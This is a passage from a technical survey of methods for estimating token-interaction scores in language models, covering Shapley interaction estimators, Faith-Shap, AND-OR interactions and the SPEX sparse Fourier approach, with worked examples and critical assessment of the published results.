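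The penalty also shifts the scores. Suppose the sample for the three-token example consists of the six partly masked inputs, and the loss is the average squared gap plus λ times the sum of the absolute scores. The minimum is then at a = −1/6 + 3λ and b = 1/2 − 3λ. With λ = 0.001, the value that Tsai and colleagues used for film reviews, the shift is small: a is −0.164 and b is 0.497. At λ = 1/18, a reaches zero and b is 1/3, which are also the Shapley-Taylor scores. Extra masks do not remove the shift, so with a fixed penalty the regression is not consistent, meaning that its scores do not converge to the exact index as the number of evaluated subsets grows. Without the penalty it is consistent, because the sampled averages in the linear system approach their exact values. Tsai and colleagues leave estimating the error after a given number of passes to future work.

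They tested the regression on a BERT model that classified the first two sentences of IMDB film reviews. Their 50 test reviews had 15 words each, so they could compute the true scores from all 32,768 subsets. The regression needed 887 forward passes on average, about seven for each of its 121 coefficients, to bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. For the other indices they used permutation sampling, which draws random orderings of the tokens and computes discrete derivatives along them. It needed 2,781 passes for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Each estimator targeted a different index, so part of the difference may arise because some indices are easier to estimate.

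The fitted pairs from this model look sensible. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never forgot" had the largest score, +0.818, although both words' individual scores were negative. In a negative review, "appalling waste" had a pair score of +0.357, probably because either word is enough to make the review negative, so the second adds less.

### KernelSHAP-IQ fits one order at a time

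Tsai and colleagues built Faith-Shap to be the solution of a regression. Whether the older Shapley interaction index also solves one was an open problem until Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, proved that it does for pairs. Their algorithm extends KernelSHAP, the standard regression for single-token Shapley values. Assuming that v(none) = 0, or that the researcher has subtracted it from every output, the steps are:

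1. Draw a sample of subsets and run the model on each.
2. Fit the single-token scores φ(i) with KernelSHAP, which is the Faith-Shap regression with ℓ = 1.
3. Subtract the fitted sum from each output. What remains is the residual.
4. Fit the pair scores φ(ij) to the residuals. A pair contributes −φ(ij)/2 to a subset that contains exactly one of its two tokens, and nothing to any other subset.
5. Subtract the pairs' contributions, fit the triples to the new residuals, and continue up to the highest order.
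6. If the scores should add up to the output, convert them to n-Shapley values.

The factor of −1/2 in step 4 corrects for joint effects that the Shapley values already include. When two tokens interact, each gets half of the joint effect in its own score. The halves add up to the right amount when both tokens are present, but when only one is present, its half should not be counted, and the pair term removes it. Triples work similarly, with a factor of 1/6 when one of their tokens is present and −1/6 when two are.

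Each order k has its own weights. A subset of s tokens has weight 1/C(n−2k, s−k) if s is between k and n−k. Smaller and larger subsets have a very large weight, 10⁶ in the implementation.

An example with four tokens shows what these weights do. The value v is 1 for the full text and 0 if any token is missing, so step 2 gives each token 1/4. By symmetry, all pairs have the same score b.

| Tokens present | Number of subsets | Residual | Contribution of the pairs | Weight in step 4 | Weight in a single regression |
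|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1/4 | −3b/2 | very large | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | −1/2 | −2b | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | −3/4 | −3b/2 | very large | 1 |

The rows for one and three tokens dominate step 4. Matching the one-token row exactly would require b = 1/6, and matching the three-token row exactly would require b = 1/2, so the best compromise is b = 1/3, the correct Shapley interaction score. The example also shows why the large weights cannot be exact constraints here, as they are in Faith-Shap, because keeping only one token and masking only that token always give the same contribution from the pairs but usually give different residuals.

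The last column shows a simpler variant that Fumagalli and colleagues call inconsistent KernelSHAP-IQ. It fits all orders together in one regression with the KernelSHAP weights. In the example, this gives b = 3/10, and more forward passes would not bring it to 1/3. The value 3/10 is the Faith-Shap score. Both regressions fit the same surrogate with the same weights and differ only in how they write its lower-order coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues noticed, but did not prove, that the variant's single-token scores are exact Shapley values, which agrees with the theorem in *PolySHAP*. The variant can be the better choice when few forward passes are available. For a small neural network that predicts house prices from eight features, it reached a mean squared error of 0.001 after 70 evaluations, compared with 85 for the consistent version.

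The proof of convergence covers single tokens, and pairs in texts of at least four tokens. For order 3 and above, convergence is a conjecture, and groups of k tokens require a text of at least 2k tokens. At these orders the large weights no longer produce the right result for very small and very large subsets, so the algorithm applies the index's exact weights to those subsets and uses the regression only for the sizes in between. Fumagalli and colleagues checked the conjecture numerically on random functions of up to 11 players, for all orders up to half the number of players, and found a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁰. After that check, it would be surprising if the formula failed for longer texts. A separate practical problem is that the algorithm fits each order to the residuals of the previous one, so errors in the pair scores carry over to the triples.

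### Estimating each score directly

A score that is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives is also a weighted sum of model outputs. SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this to avoid the regression. They write the score of a group T as

sum of v(S) · γ(|S|, |S∩T|) over all subsets S

where the weight γ depends only on the size of S and on how many of the group's tokens it contains. For the Shapley interaction index, with t = |T|, s = |S| and r = |S∩T|,

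γ = (−1)^(t−r) · (n−t−s+r)! · (s−r)! / (n−t+1)!

The estimator draws K subsets with known probabilities p(S) and averages v(S) · γ / p(S). Only γ changes from group to group, so each forward pass contributes to the score of every group. Permutation sampling is far less efficient for the same index, because an ordering contributes only to the scores of groups whose tokens are adjacent in it.

SHAP-IQ is unbiased, which means that its estimates are correct on average for any budget, and it is consistent. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

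probability that the error exceeds ε ≤ σ² / (K · ε²)

Here σ² is the variance of a single weighted output. The researcher can estimate σ² from the sample and so attach an error estimate to each score.

The variance can be large. For a pair in the three-token example, suppose that the eight subsets are equally likely to be drawn. The full text then contributes (1/2)/(1/8) = 4 and the other seven subsets contribute 0. The mean is 1/2, but the variance is 7/4, so it takes 175 draws to bring the standard error down to 0.1, even though the function has only eight values. SHAP-IQ reduces the variance by evaluating all of the smallest and largest subsets exactly when the budget allows, and sampling only the sizes in between. In one comparison of n-Shapley values up to order 4, Fumagalli and colleagues got better estimates by leaving out the random part, which removed the noise but introduced bias.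 The noise gets worse with longer texts and larger groups, and Thies and colleagues derive a variance bound that grows like n^(k−1) for groups of k ≥ 2 tokens.

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, reduce the variance by stratification, which means sorting the subsets into similar classes and averaging within each class. For a pair i, j, the Shapley interaction score is the average, over c = 0 to n−2, of

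m(both, c) − m(i, c) − m(j, c) + m(neither, c)

where m(both, c) is the mean output over all subsets that contain i, j and exactly c other tokens, and the other three means follow the same pattern. Every masked input belongs to exactly one class for each pair, so one forward pass updates one mean for every pair. Outputs within a class tend to be similar, because the number of tokens present and the status of i and j are fixed, and only the variation within classes adds to the error. In the three-token example, each class contains a single subset and the variance is zero.

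For pairs, Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased and that

mean squared error ≤ (2/B) · sum of the variances within the sampled classes

where B is the number of passes left after some preliminary ones. These include a warm-up that puts at least one output into every class. For all pairs of a 14-token text, the warm-up takes 4,004 passes by their formula, a quarter of the whole table. Their experiments skip it, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the version that people use. The number of classes also limits the method's reach. With 100 tokens there are about 2 million for pairs and 127 million for triples.

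### The estimators compared on a language model

In the *KernelSHAP-IQ* paper, Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to rate film reviews from −1 to 1. The text had 14 tokens, which gives 16,384 subsets. The table lists the average number of forward passes each estimator needed to reach a given mean squared error.

| Estimator | Error of 0.001 | Error of 0.0005 |
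|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP-IQ | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Inconsistent KernelSHAP-IQ | never | never |
| SVARM-IQ | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| SHAP-IQ | 5,500 | 7,200 |
| Permutation sampling | over 16,384 | over 16,384 |

A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 per score. The two best estimators reach it with a sixth of the passes needed to compute the scores exactly. Permutation sampling needs more passes than the exact computation. KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ were equally good for pairs, and KernelSHAP-IQ was slightly better for single tokens and triples. On a vision transformer, SVARM-IQ was better for pairs.

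For Faith-Shap, regression did better than SHAP-IQ on the same kind of language model, and better than SVARM-IQ on an image classifier. But on synthetic functions with 30 inputs, SHAP-IQ had the lower error, possibly because those functions contained interactions of all sizes, which a surrogate limited to pairs fits poorly.

The choice also depends on which groups and indices the researcher wants. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ can estimate a few selected groups, and they can compute several indices from the same forward passes. A regression has to fit all groups together and estimates only one index. In the shapiq package, KernelSHAP-IQ covers only the Shapley interaction index and the n-Shapley values derived from it, and the Faith-Shap regression covers only Faith-Shap. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ cover the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, although for Faith-Shap they estimate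 only the groups of maximum order.

### How the cost grows

For an input of n tokens, a regression with groups of up to ℓ tokens has roughly n^ℓ/ℓ! unknowns. With 20 tokens, there are 211 unknowns for groups of up to two and 1,351 for groups of up to three. With 100 tokens, there are 5,051 and 166,751. Plain least squares needs at least one forward pass per unknown. It also requires solving a linear system whose matrix has a row and a column for each unknown. For groups of up to three among 100 tokens, that matrix has 28 billion entries and takes about 220 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The LASSO also has to include every candidate group. The sampling estimators don't solve a linear system, but they also keep at least one running average per group.

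Exact computation reaches its limit sooner, because each additional token doubles the size of the table. The benchmark functions in shapiq that come with complete tables have at most 16 players, or 65,536 subsets. In the experiment with DistilBERT, which is very small by current standards, a forward pass took 13 to 18 milliseconds on a laptop, including overhead. At that rate, the million entries for 20 tokens would take four to five hours.

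### Exact Faith-Shap with tensor trains

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the computation of Faith-Shap scores from the completed table of outputs. It starts from the exact formula, which has two linear steps. The first converts the outputs into Möbius coefficients. The second gives each group of up to ℓ tokens a correction from the larger groups that contain it. Written as a matrix, each step would have 2ⁿ rows and columns, or about 10¹² entries for 20 tokens. A tensor train represents such a matrix as a chain of small arrays, one per token.

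The Möbius step updates a table of subset values one token at a time. For every subset that contains the current token, it takes the subset's value and subtracts the value of the same subset without that token. After the last token, the table holds the Möbius coefficients. The whole step takes about n · 2ⁿ operations for n tokens.

The correction is harder, but its coefficients depend only on the sizes of the smaller and the larger group. The algorithm can therefore go through the tokens while keeping a running count for each group. Each token belongs to both groups, to the larger one only, or to neither. After the last token, the two counts determine the coefficient. There are at most (ℓ+1)(n+1) combinations of counts, so the arrays in the chain stay small.

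Kim and Lee report that, for groups of up to three features, their method took 0.025 seconds with 14 features, compared with 2.0 seconds for the exact mode of shapiq and 6.9 seconds for a direct implementation of the formula. With 20 features, their method took 8 seconds, while shapiq ran out of memory and the direct implementation took more than an hour. Their scores matched those from the direct implementation to within rounding error.

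Part of this advantage comes from weaknesses in the competing software. The version of shapiq that Kim and Lee tested stored the regression weights as a full matrix with 4ⁿ entries, although only the 2ⁿ on its diagonal are nonzero. In theory, the new method is faster only for groups of four or more, because its running time is proportional to ℓ²n³ · 2ⁿ and that of the direct formula to n^ℓ · 2ⁿ. Kim and Lee attribute the gains for pairs and triples to constant factors.

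The more important limitation for a language model is that the method needs all 2ⁿ outputs as input. Kim and Lee tested it on tabular data with decision trees and small neural networks, which take little compute to evaluate, and put the limit at about 25 features, or 34 million outputs. For 20 tokens, a transformer would need about a million forward passes to produce the outputs before the method's 8-second computation could start.

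## Fitting AND and OR interactions by minimising a sum of absolute values

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University use optimization to choose among many expansions that all reproduce the model's outputs exactly. They pick the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. An interaction index, by contrast, has a fixed definition, and researchers estimate its value for each group of tokens.

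### AND terms and OR terms

The Möbius expansion uses only AND terms, which count if every token in a group is present. An OR term counts if at least one token in its group is present. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes how to combine the two. The technique came out of work on a network that plays Go. The paper's example for text is "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative.

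Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, show the benefit with a function that contains "x4 or x5", which is 1 if at least one of the two inputs is present. Describing it takes one OR term with weight 1, or three AND terms: +1 for x4, +1 for x5 and −1 for the pair, because the sum would otherwise be 2 when both are present. The gap widens for larger groups. The OR of ten tokens discussed earlier has 1,023 Möbius terms, and an AND of ten tokens needs 1,023 OR terms.

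If an expansion uses only OR terms, its weights are

I_or(S) = −sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(all tokens except those in T) over all T contained in S

for every nonempty group S, and the constant is v(none). "At least one is present" is the opposite of "all are masked", so an OR term is an AND term with masked and present tokens exchanged, as *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) derives. While a group's Möbius coefficient is its discrete derivative with every other token masked, its OR weight is the derivative with every other token present, with the sign reversed for groups of even size.

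### One free parameter per subset

Li and Zhang assume that a model's output mixes both kinds of term, so they split it into two parts:

v_and(S) = 0.5 · v(S) + γ(S)

v_or(S) = 0.5 · v(S) − γ(S)

AND terms describe the first part, and OR terms describe the second. Each subset S has its own parameter γ(S), which can be any number. These parameters determine all the weights. Li and Zhang prove this for the OR terms, and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) restates the corresponding result for AND terms.

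The two parts always add up to v(S), because γ(S) cancels. The sum of all active terms therefore equals the model's output on each of the 2ⁿ masked inputs, whatever γ is. The literature calls this property universal matching. Chen and colleagues point out that it holds even if the optimization stops before it reaches the best solution. A perfect match is therefore no evidence for a particular choice of γ, and the method needs another criterion:

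loss = sum of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| over all groups S

This is the LASSO penalty without the squared error. It selects for small weights, in the hope that most of them will be zero.

We can see what the loss does in the earlier example, where v(none) = 0, v(never) = −1, v(fails) = −1 and v(both) = 1. The table compares four choices of γ, all of which reproduce these values.

| Choice of γ | AND: never | AND: fails | AND: both | OR: never | OR: fails | OR: both | Loss |
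|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = v/2 (AND terms only) | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| γ = −v/2 (OR terms only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| γ = 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 6 |
| γ with the lowest loss | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The best solution has only two terms: an OR term that lowers the output by 1 if either word is present, and an AND term that raises it by 2 if both are. This is shorter than the Möbius expansion and arguably closer to how a reader would describe the sentence. But the pair's AND weight is 2, while its Möbius coefficient is 3. The AND weight comes from v_and, which the optimization chose, so it can't be measured by masking the two words.

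Several studies of language models use these interactions, including work on prompts (Qin and colleagues), fine-tuning (*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, 2026), pruning (*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, 2026), and legal judgments (*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, 2024). A later section covers their findings.

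### The loss is convex, but its minimum is not unique

Each weight is a sum of outputs and γ values with fixed coefficients, so it is a linear function of γ plus a constant. The absolute value of such a function is convex, and so is the loss, which is a sum of these absolute values. Any local minimum of the loss is therefore a global minimum.

The problem is also equivalent to a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Each weight I has its own bound t, with −t ≤ I ≤ t, and the program minimizes the sum of the bounds. For ten tokens, it has 1,024 values of γ, 2,048 bounds and 4,096 inequalities, a modest size for standard software. A linear program solver can also prove that its solution has the lowest possible loss.

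Chen and colleagues use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves γ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and the solutions lie at these kinks. With a fixed step size, γ therefore keeps jumping around the minimum at a distance that depends on the step size. If the steps shrink towards zero slowly enough, the lowest loss reached so far converges to the minimum. In practice the small weights end up near zero but not exactly zero, so researchers set a threshold, often 5% of the largest weight, and discard the weights below it.

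Convexity guarantees a single lowest value of the loss, but many different sets of weights can reach it. In the simplest case, a group of one token, "all tokens are present" and "at least one token is present" mean the same thing, so a token with a total weight of 1 can have an AND weight of 1, an OR weight of 1, or 0.5 of each, all with the same loss.

Pairs have a more serious ambiguity. Suppose that "boring" lowers a review's score by 2, "disappointing" lowers it by 1, and both together lower it by 3, so that there is no joint effect. Two single weights, −2 and −1, describe this with a loss of 3. But the following weights also give the right output in every case:

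- "boring" alone: −1
- the pair's AND term: −1
- the pair's OR term: −1

Their loss is 3 as well. The first description contains no interaction, while the second contains two.

The same exchange is possible at any minimum where two tokens have individual weights of the same sign. Subtracting a small amount of that sign from each individual weight and adding it to both the pair's AND weight and its OR weight leaves every output unchanged. This reduces the first two absolute values by that amount and increases the other two by at most that amount, so the loss cannot rise. It cannot fall either, because the weights were already at a minimum. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't determine whether two tokens interact when they push the output in the same direction.

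Larger groups allow similar exchanges. When every term is active, the weights of all nonempty groups add up to v(all) − v(none), so the sum of their absolute values is at least |v(all) − v(none)|. Any description in which these weights are all positive reaches this lower bound, however many terms it has. A small sum of absolute values is therefore only a rough substitute for a small number of terms.

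Li and Zhang usually start the optimization at γ = 0. This makes the result repeatable, and in the "boring" example it gives a sensible answer, because γ = 0 already has the minimum loss and puts no weight on the pair. But repeatability does not show that other solutions are worse.

### Two random starts with little overlap

Chen and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. Using BERT models trained on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, they ran the optimization twice for the same model and sentence. Each time they drew the starting values of γ from a normal distribution with variance 1. They then compared the 100 largest AND interactions from the two runs, and did the same for the 100 largest OR interactions.

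| Model | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.90% | 16.18% |
| BERT-large | 17.84% | 20.90% |

Chen and colleagues quote 21%, the highest of the four figures. Ten tokens form 1,024 groups, so two random selections of 100 groups would overlap by about 10% on average. The overlap for BERT-base's AND interactions is barely above that level.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to two "local minima" with similar loss values. Since the loss is convex, all local minima must have the same loss. The runs therefore either reached different, equally good solutions or stopped before reaching the minimum.

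Ties between single tokens can explain little, because ten tokens account for at most ten of the 100 entries in a list. Exchanges among pairs and larger groups could explain more, but nobody has measured how far they extend for a real BERT output.

Unfinished optimization looks at least as likely. The weight for a group of m tokens is a signed sum of 2ᵐ values of γ, so small random starting values produce large weights. With ten tokens, the random start gives an expected loss of about 10,700 even for a model that always returns zero. Until the descent removes nearly all of this loss, the largest weights will mostly reflect the random start rather than the model's own interactions.

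A linear-programming solver could find the true minimum, and comparing it with the loss of each run would show whether the run had reached it. Two more linear programs per group could find the smallest and largest weights the group can have without raising the loss above that minimum. If that whole range were well away from zero, it would be a much stronger finding than a nonzero weight from a single run.

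### Noise in high-order interactions

The growth with group size is a problem even without a random start, because random errors in the model's outputs accumulate in a Möbius coefficient. Chen and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent with variance σ², AND and OR interactions of order m both have a variance of 2ᵐ · σ². The standard deviation is then 5.7σ for five tokens and 32σ for ten, so small irregularities in the outputs can look like large interactions among many tokens.

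The usual remedy is to add an error term ε(S) for each subset and fit it together with γ:

v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S) + ε(S)

The researcher limits the size of ε(S) to a small share of |v(all) − v(none)|, the total change in the output. Li and Zhang suggest 5%, Ren and colleagues use 4%, and Chen and colleagues use 2%. If a step takes ε(S) past the limit, the algorithm clips it to the limit. The problem remains a linear program, but the terms reproduce the outputs only to within this error.

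The limit is less strict than it looks because the optimization chooses the signs of the errors, so their effects on a weight can all add up. For a group of five tokens, 32 errors of 4% can change a weight by up to 1.28 times the total change in the output. Random errors with a standard deviation of 4% would typically change it by only 0.23 times the total change. The error term can therefore remove large interactions as well as noise.

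This affects the evidence for sparsity, because Ren and colleagues removed noise in this way both when they showed that high-order interactions were close to zero and when they counted the large ones. Their result still shows that an expansion with few large weights stays within 4% of every output, but it does not show that the model's own high-order coefficients are small.

### Fitting several models together

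Chen and colleagues propose to choose among solutions by comparing models. If two models trained for the same task both have an interaction, they consider it more trustworthy than one that appears in a single model. For each group, their loss counts only the largest weight across the models:

sum of max over models of |I_and(S)| + sum of max over models of |I_or(S)|

If two models each have a weight of 2, the loss is 2 when the weights belong to the same group and 4 when they belong to different groups. Minimising the loss therefore favours solutions in which the models use the same groups. Chen and colleagues call it a row-maximum loss because they arrange the weights in a matrix with one row per group and one column per model.

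On its own, this loss allows unnecessary terms. If one model gives a group a weight of 2, another model can give it any weight between −2 and 2 without increasing the loss. Chen and colleagues therefore add the ordinary sum of absolute values over all models, multiplied by a factor α between 0 and 1. When they raised α from 0 to 1, the number of large interactions changed little, but the models had fewer interactions in common.

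Chen and colleagues also tie the models' parameters together by making each model's γ(S) the sum of a shared part and a model-specific part. The model-specific part can be at most half of the average change in output between the full and the fully masked text. They justify this by assuming that well-trained models split their outputs in similar ways, and they describe the optimization as difficult without this tie. The shared part may speed up the descent, but the difficulty cannot come from bad local minima, since the combined loss is also convex.

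The first experiment used BERT-base and BERT-large on SST-2. In one sentence with ten selected tokens, the two models shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions when fitted jointly, compared with 16 when Chen and colleagues fitted each model separately. The second experiment used LLaMA and OPT-1.3B to predict the next word in passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The joint loss again increased the overlap, but by less than for the BERT models. LLaMA and OPT-1.3B already shared more interactions than the BERT models when fitted separately, as did LLaMA and Aquila-7B. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models retain more wrongly learned interactions, but they did not test this directly.

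These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The test counts shared interactions, which the loss rewards, so the count should rise even if the additional interactions don't reflect how either model makes its predictions. A useful control would be to fit interactions for two models trained on unrelated tasks and measure how much overlap the loss creates between them.

The comparison with separate fits helps with the earlier puzzle. Two different BERT models, each fitted on its own, shared 16 of 50 interactions (32%), while two fits of a single model from different random starting values shared at most 21%. The comparison is rough, because the 32% comes from one sentence and from shorter lists. Still, it would be odd for two fits of the same model to overlap less than fits of two different models, and the random starting values are the most plausible reason that they did.

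In all experiments, the models shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions are more stable. Noise also contributes to this pattern, because it grows with order and differs between models.

### The sparsity theorem

The method is useful only if a few interactions are enough. Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, reported that this was the case for trained networks, and the later theorem of Ren and colleagues gives conditions for it. The theorem concerns the ordinary Möbius coefficients I(S), and an earlier section described its three conditions in words. For the exact versions, let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(none) over all subsets S of m tokens. The conditions are:

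1. I(S) = 0 for every group of more than M tokens, where M is smaller than n.
2. ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. For m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), for some positive constant p.

With p = 1, for example, the third condition requires a text with half of its tokens to have, on average, at least half of the full effect.

The proof works with A(k), the sum of all interactions of order k. A given group of k tokens lies inside a random subset of m tokens with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

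ū(m) = sum of [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A(k) over k = 1 to M

The second and third conditions together keep ū(m) between 0 and m^p · ū(1). From this, Ren and colleagues derive that A(k) grows at most like n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction. The last step turns a sum into a count. If R(k) is the number of interactions of order k whose size is at least τ, then

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

Here η(k) is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same interactions. It is close to zero if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel.

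For fixed τ and η, the number of large interactions therefore grows like a power of n, while the number of groups grows like 2ⁿ. Ren and colleagues measured p on texts with ten selected words and found values of about 0.9 to 1.5. They also compared the actual average number of large interactions per sentence with the bound. They set M to 9.

| Model | Large interactions | Bound | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
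| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 | 1,024 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 | 1,024 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 | 1,024 |

The bound holds, as it would for any function. By the definition of η(k), |A(k)| / |η(k)| is the sum of the absolute values of the interactions, and dividing that sum by τ always gives at least the number of interactions larger than τ. The substantive part of the theorem is the growth of A(k) with n, which depends on δ and η(k). A researcher can compute these only from the interactions themselves. All these measurements also use ten words, so they cannot show how the number of interactions larger than τ grows with the length of the text.

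Later papers quote the result with different exponents. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) gives a range of 0.9 to 1.2. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.5 to 2 and describes the count as proven. For ten tokens, an exponent of 0.9 gives about 8 interactions and an exponent of 2 gives 100, before any constant factor. The theorem does not specify the exponent p, so all of these ranges are empirical.

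### Objections to the conditions

With ten tokens and M = 9, the first condition excludes only the group of all ten tokens. A smaller M would make the condition a stronger claim, but one less certain to hold. For the HotpotQA questions in an earlier section, groups of up to four sentences still left 16% of the variation unexplained. Ren and colleagues reply that an AND among, say, 100 inputs would be an over-fitted pattern that networks rarely learn. They accept that a large OR, such as many blue patches that each indicate sky, produces many high-order coefficients, and suggest treating it as a single concept, which is what OR terms do.

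Negation can violate the second condition. In the two-word example, the average change is −1 with one word present and +1 with both, so it first falls and then rises. Such effects may average out in longer texts, and most of the tested sentences satisfied the condition. However, Ren and colleagues had already discarded sentences where the model predicted a stop word such as "the", or where the full text raised the output by less than a set amount, so the share among ordinary sentences could be lower. They attribute the failures to incomplete training. Interactions were also sparse in the sentences that failed the condition, but the theorem does not explain that sparsity.

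The third condition holds for every text with a positive ū(1) if p is large enough, so it matters only when p is small. To show a case where p is not small, Ren and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The network classified all its training sequences correctly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. They say the theorem identifies conditions under which interactions are sparse and does not guarantee sparsity for every network or task.

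*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* both argue that the theorem's proof extends to OR interactions, because an OR is an AND with masking reversed. But the theorem's conditions must then also hold with masking reversed. Masking a single token must, on average, have at least 1/n^p of the effect of masking them all. A text in which many words repeat the same point may not meet this condition, since masking one of them changes little.

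### Are these interactions the model's primitives?

Papers in this line of work call the large interactions "primitives". Cheng and colleagues write that one can roughly consider them the inference patterns the network uses. The main argument is that a short list of interactions predicts the outputs on all 2ⁿ masked inputs, so the list must reflect something about the model.

The fitted weights reflect the model's input-output behaviour, but different internal steps can produce the same behaviour. A network could compute "x4 or x5" directly, or it could add the two inputs and subtract their product. The outputs are identical, so the AND-OR method would return the same weights for both. Finding out which method a network uses requires looking at its internal components.

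Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying that universal matching does not ultimately guarantee faithfulness and that there is no standard way to split the output into its two parts. They appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest explanation is usually the most faithful, especially if it also fits other models. This is a reasonable rule for choosing a readable summary, but it needs separate evidence as a claim about the network. Training does not have to produce the simplest mechanism, and minimising the sum of absolute values does not always find the simplest description.

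The threshold raises a similar question, because an interaction at 4% of the largest weight counts as noise while one at 6% counts as a primitive. Ren and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that most interactions below it are zero, since 2ᵐ outputs are very unlikely to nearly cancel by chance. They note that this holds only if the outputs contain no noise. They also write that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are the ultimate explanation of a network.

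### The cost of the full table

For each model, the method needs the full table of 2ⁿ outputs. It then fits 2ⁿ values of γ, and another 2ⁿ error terms if it removes noise. Ten tokens therefore require 1,024 forward passes and up to 2,048 parameters. The optimization does not run the model again, but each step recomputes all 2ⁿ⁺¹ weights.

Researchers therefore keep n small. Chen and colleagues select 8 to 10 tokens per input at random, excluding stop words, and leave the rest unmasked. At this size, an SST-2 sentence took 45 seconds on average for the two BERT models together, and a SQuAD passage took 47 seconds for LLaMA and OPT-1.3B. They also fitted interactions for BERT-base on sentences in which all 15 tokens could be masked, which takes 32,768 passes per sentence, and found that the large interactions still matched the outputs closely. Ren and colleagues use ten words that people had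 marked as meaningful, and mention the words with the largest Shapley values as an alternative. Cheng and colleagues treat all tokens of a word as one unit.

Leaving some words permanently unmasked changes what the weights mean. Suppose "never" is part of the fixed background and only "fails" can be masked. The output is −1 without "fails" and 1 with it, so "fails" gets a positive weight of 2, and the interaction with "never" that explains this weight does not appear in the result. If ten words in a 30-word passage are selected at random to be maskable, only about one pair in ten has both words in the selection.

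## Finding the few large interactions in long inputs with a sparse Fourier transform

The fitting methods described so far either list every candidate group or need the full table of outputs, and neither is possible for a text of several hundred words. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX (Spectral Explainer) to handle inputs of about 1,000 tokens without doing either. It assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. It uses masks designed so that each large coefficient produces a recognisable pattern in the outputs, and it identifies the groups from these patterns.

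A text of 100 tokens has about 79 million groups of up to five tokens, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about 8 trillion. SPEX uses 31,488 masks for 100 tokens. With that many masks, a LASSO over the 79 million groups would need a table of 2.5 trillion entries.

### Masks that add coefficients into bins

SPEX draws b random sets of tokens, each containing about half the text. It then runs the model on all 2ᵇ combinations of these sets, including the empty one, which masks every token. For each combination, SPEX keeps the tokens that appear in an odd number of its sets and masks the rest.

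A Fourier transform of these 2ᵇ outputs gives 2ᵇ numbers, called bins:

U(j) = sum of F(T) over all groups T with label j

Each group has a label of b bits. Bit r is 1 if the group contains an odd number of tokens from set r, and 0 otherwise. Two groups with the same label have the same sign on all 2ᵇ masks, so their coefficients are added together and cannot be separated using these outputs. This is called aliasing in signal processing. With b = 8, all 2ⁿ coefficients fall into 256 bins, one for each label. If only about a hundred coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient, and Kang and colleagues call such a bin a singleton.

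Suppose that in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" have the same effects as in the earlier example and the other four words have none. The pair then has a Fourier coefficient of 0.75, while "never", "fails" and the empty group have −0.25 each. Let b = 2, with the sets A = {Her, never, to} and B = {acting, never, impress}.

| Combination | Words kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
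| neither set | none | 0 |
| A | Her, never, to | −1 |
| B | acting, never, impress | −1 |
| A and B | Her, acting, to, impress | 0 |

"Never" is in both sets and "fails" is in neither, so the pair has the label 11. The value of its bin is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, which is the sum of the pair's 0.75 and the −0.25 of "never", which has the same label.

### Shifts that change the signs

The value 0.5 is not enough to identify the group that produced it, so SPEX runs the same masks again with a chosen set of tokens flipped, so that kept tokens in the set become masked and masked ones become kept. This operation, called a shift, reverses the sign of F(T) if the group T contains an odd number of flipped tokens and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each shift gives one bit about the largest coefficient in every bin.

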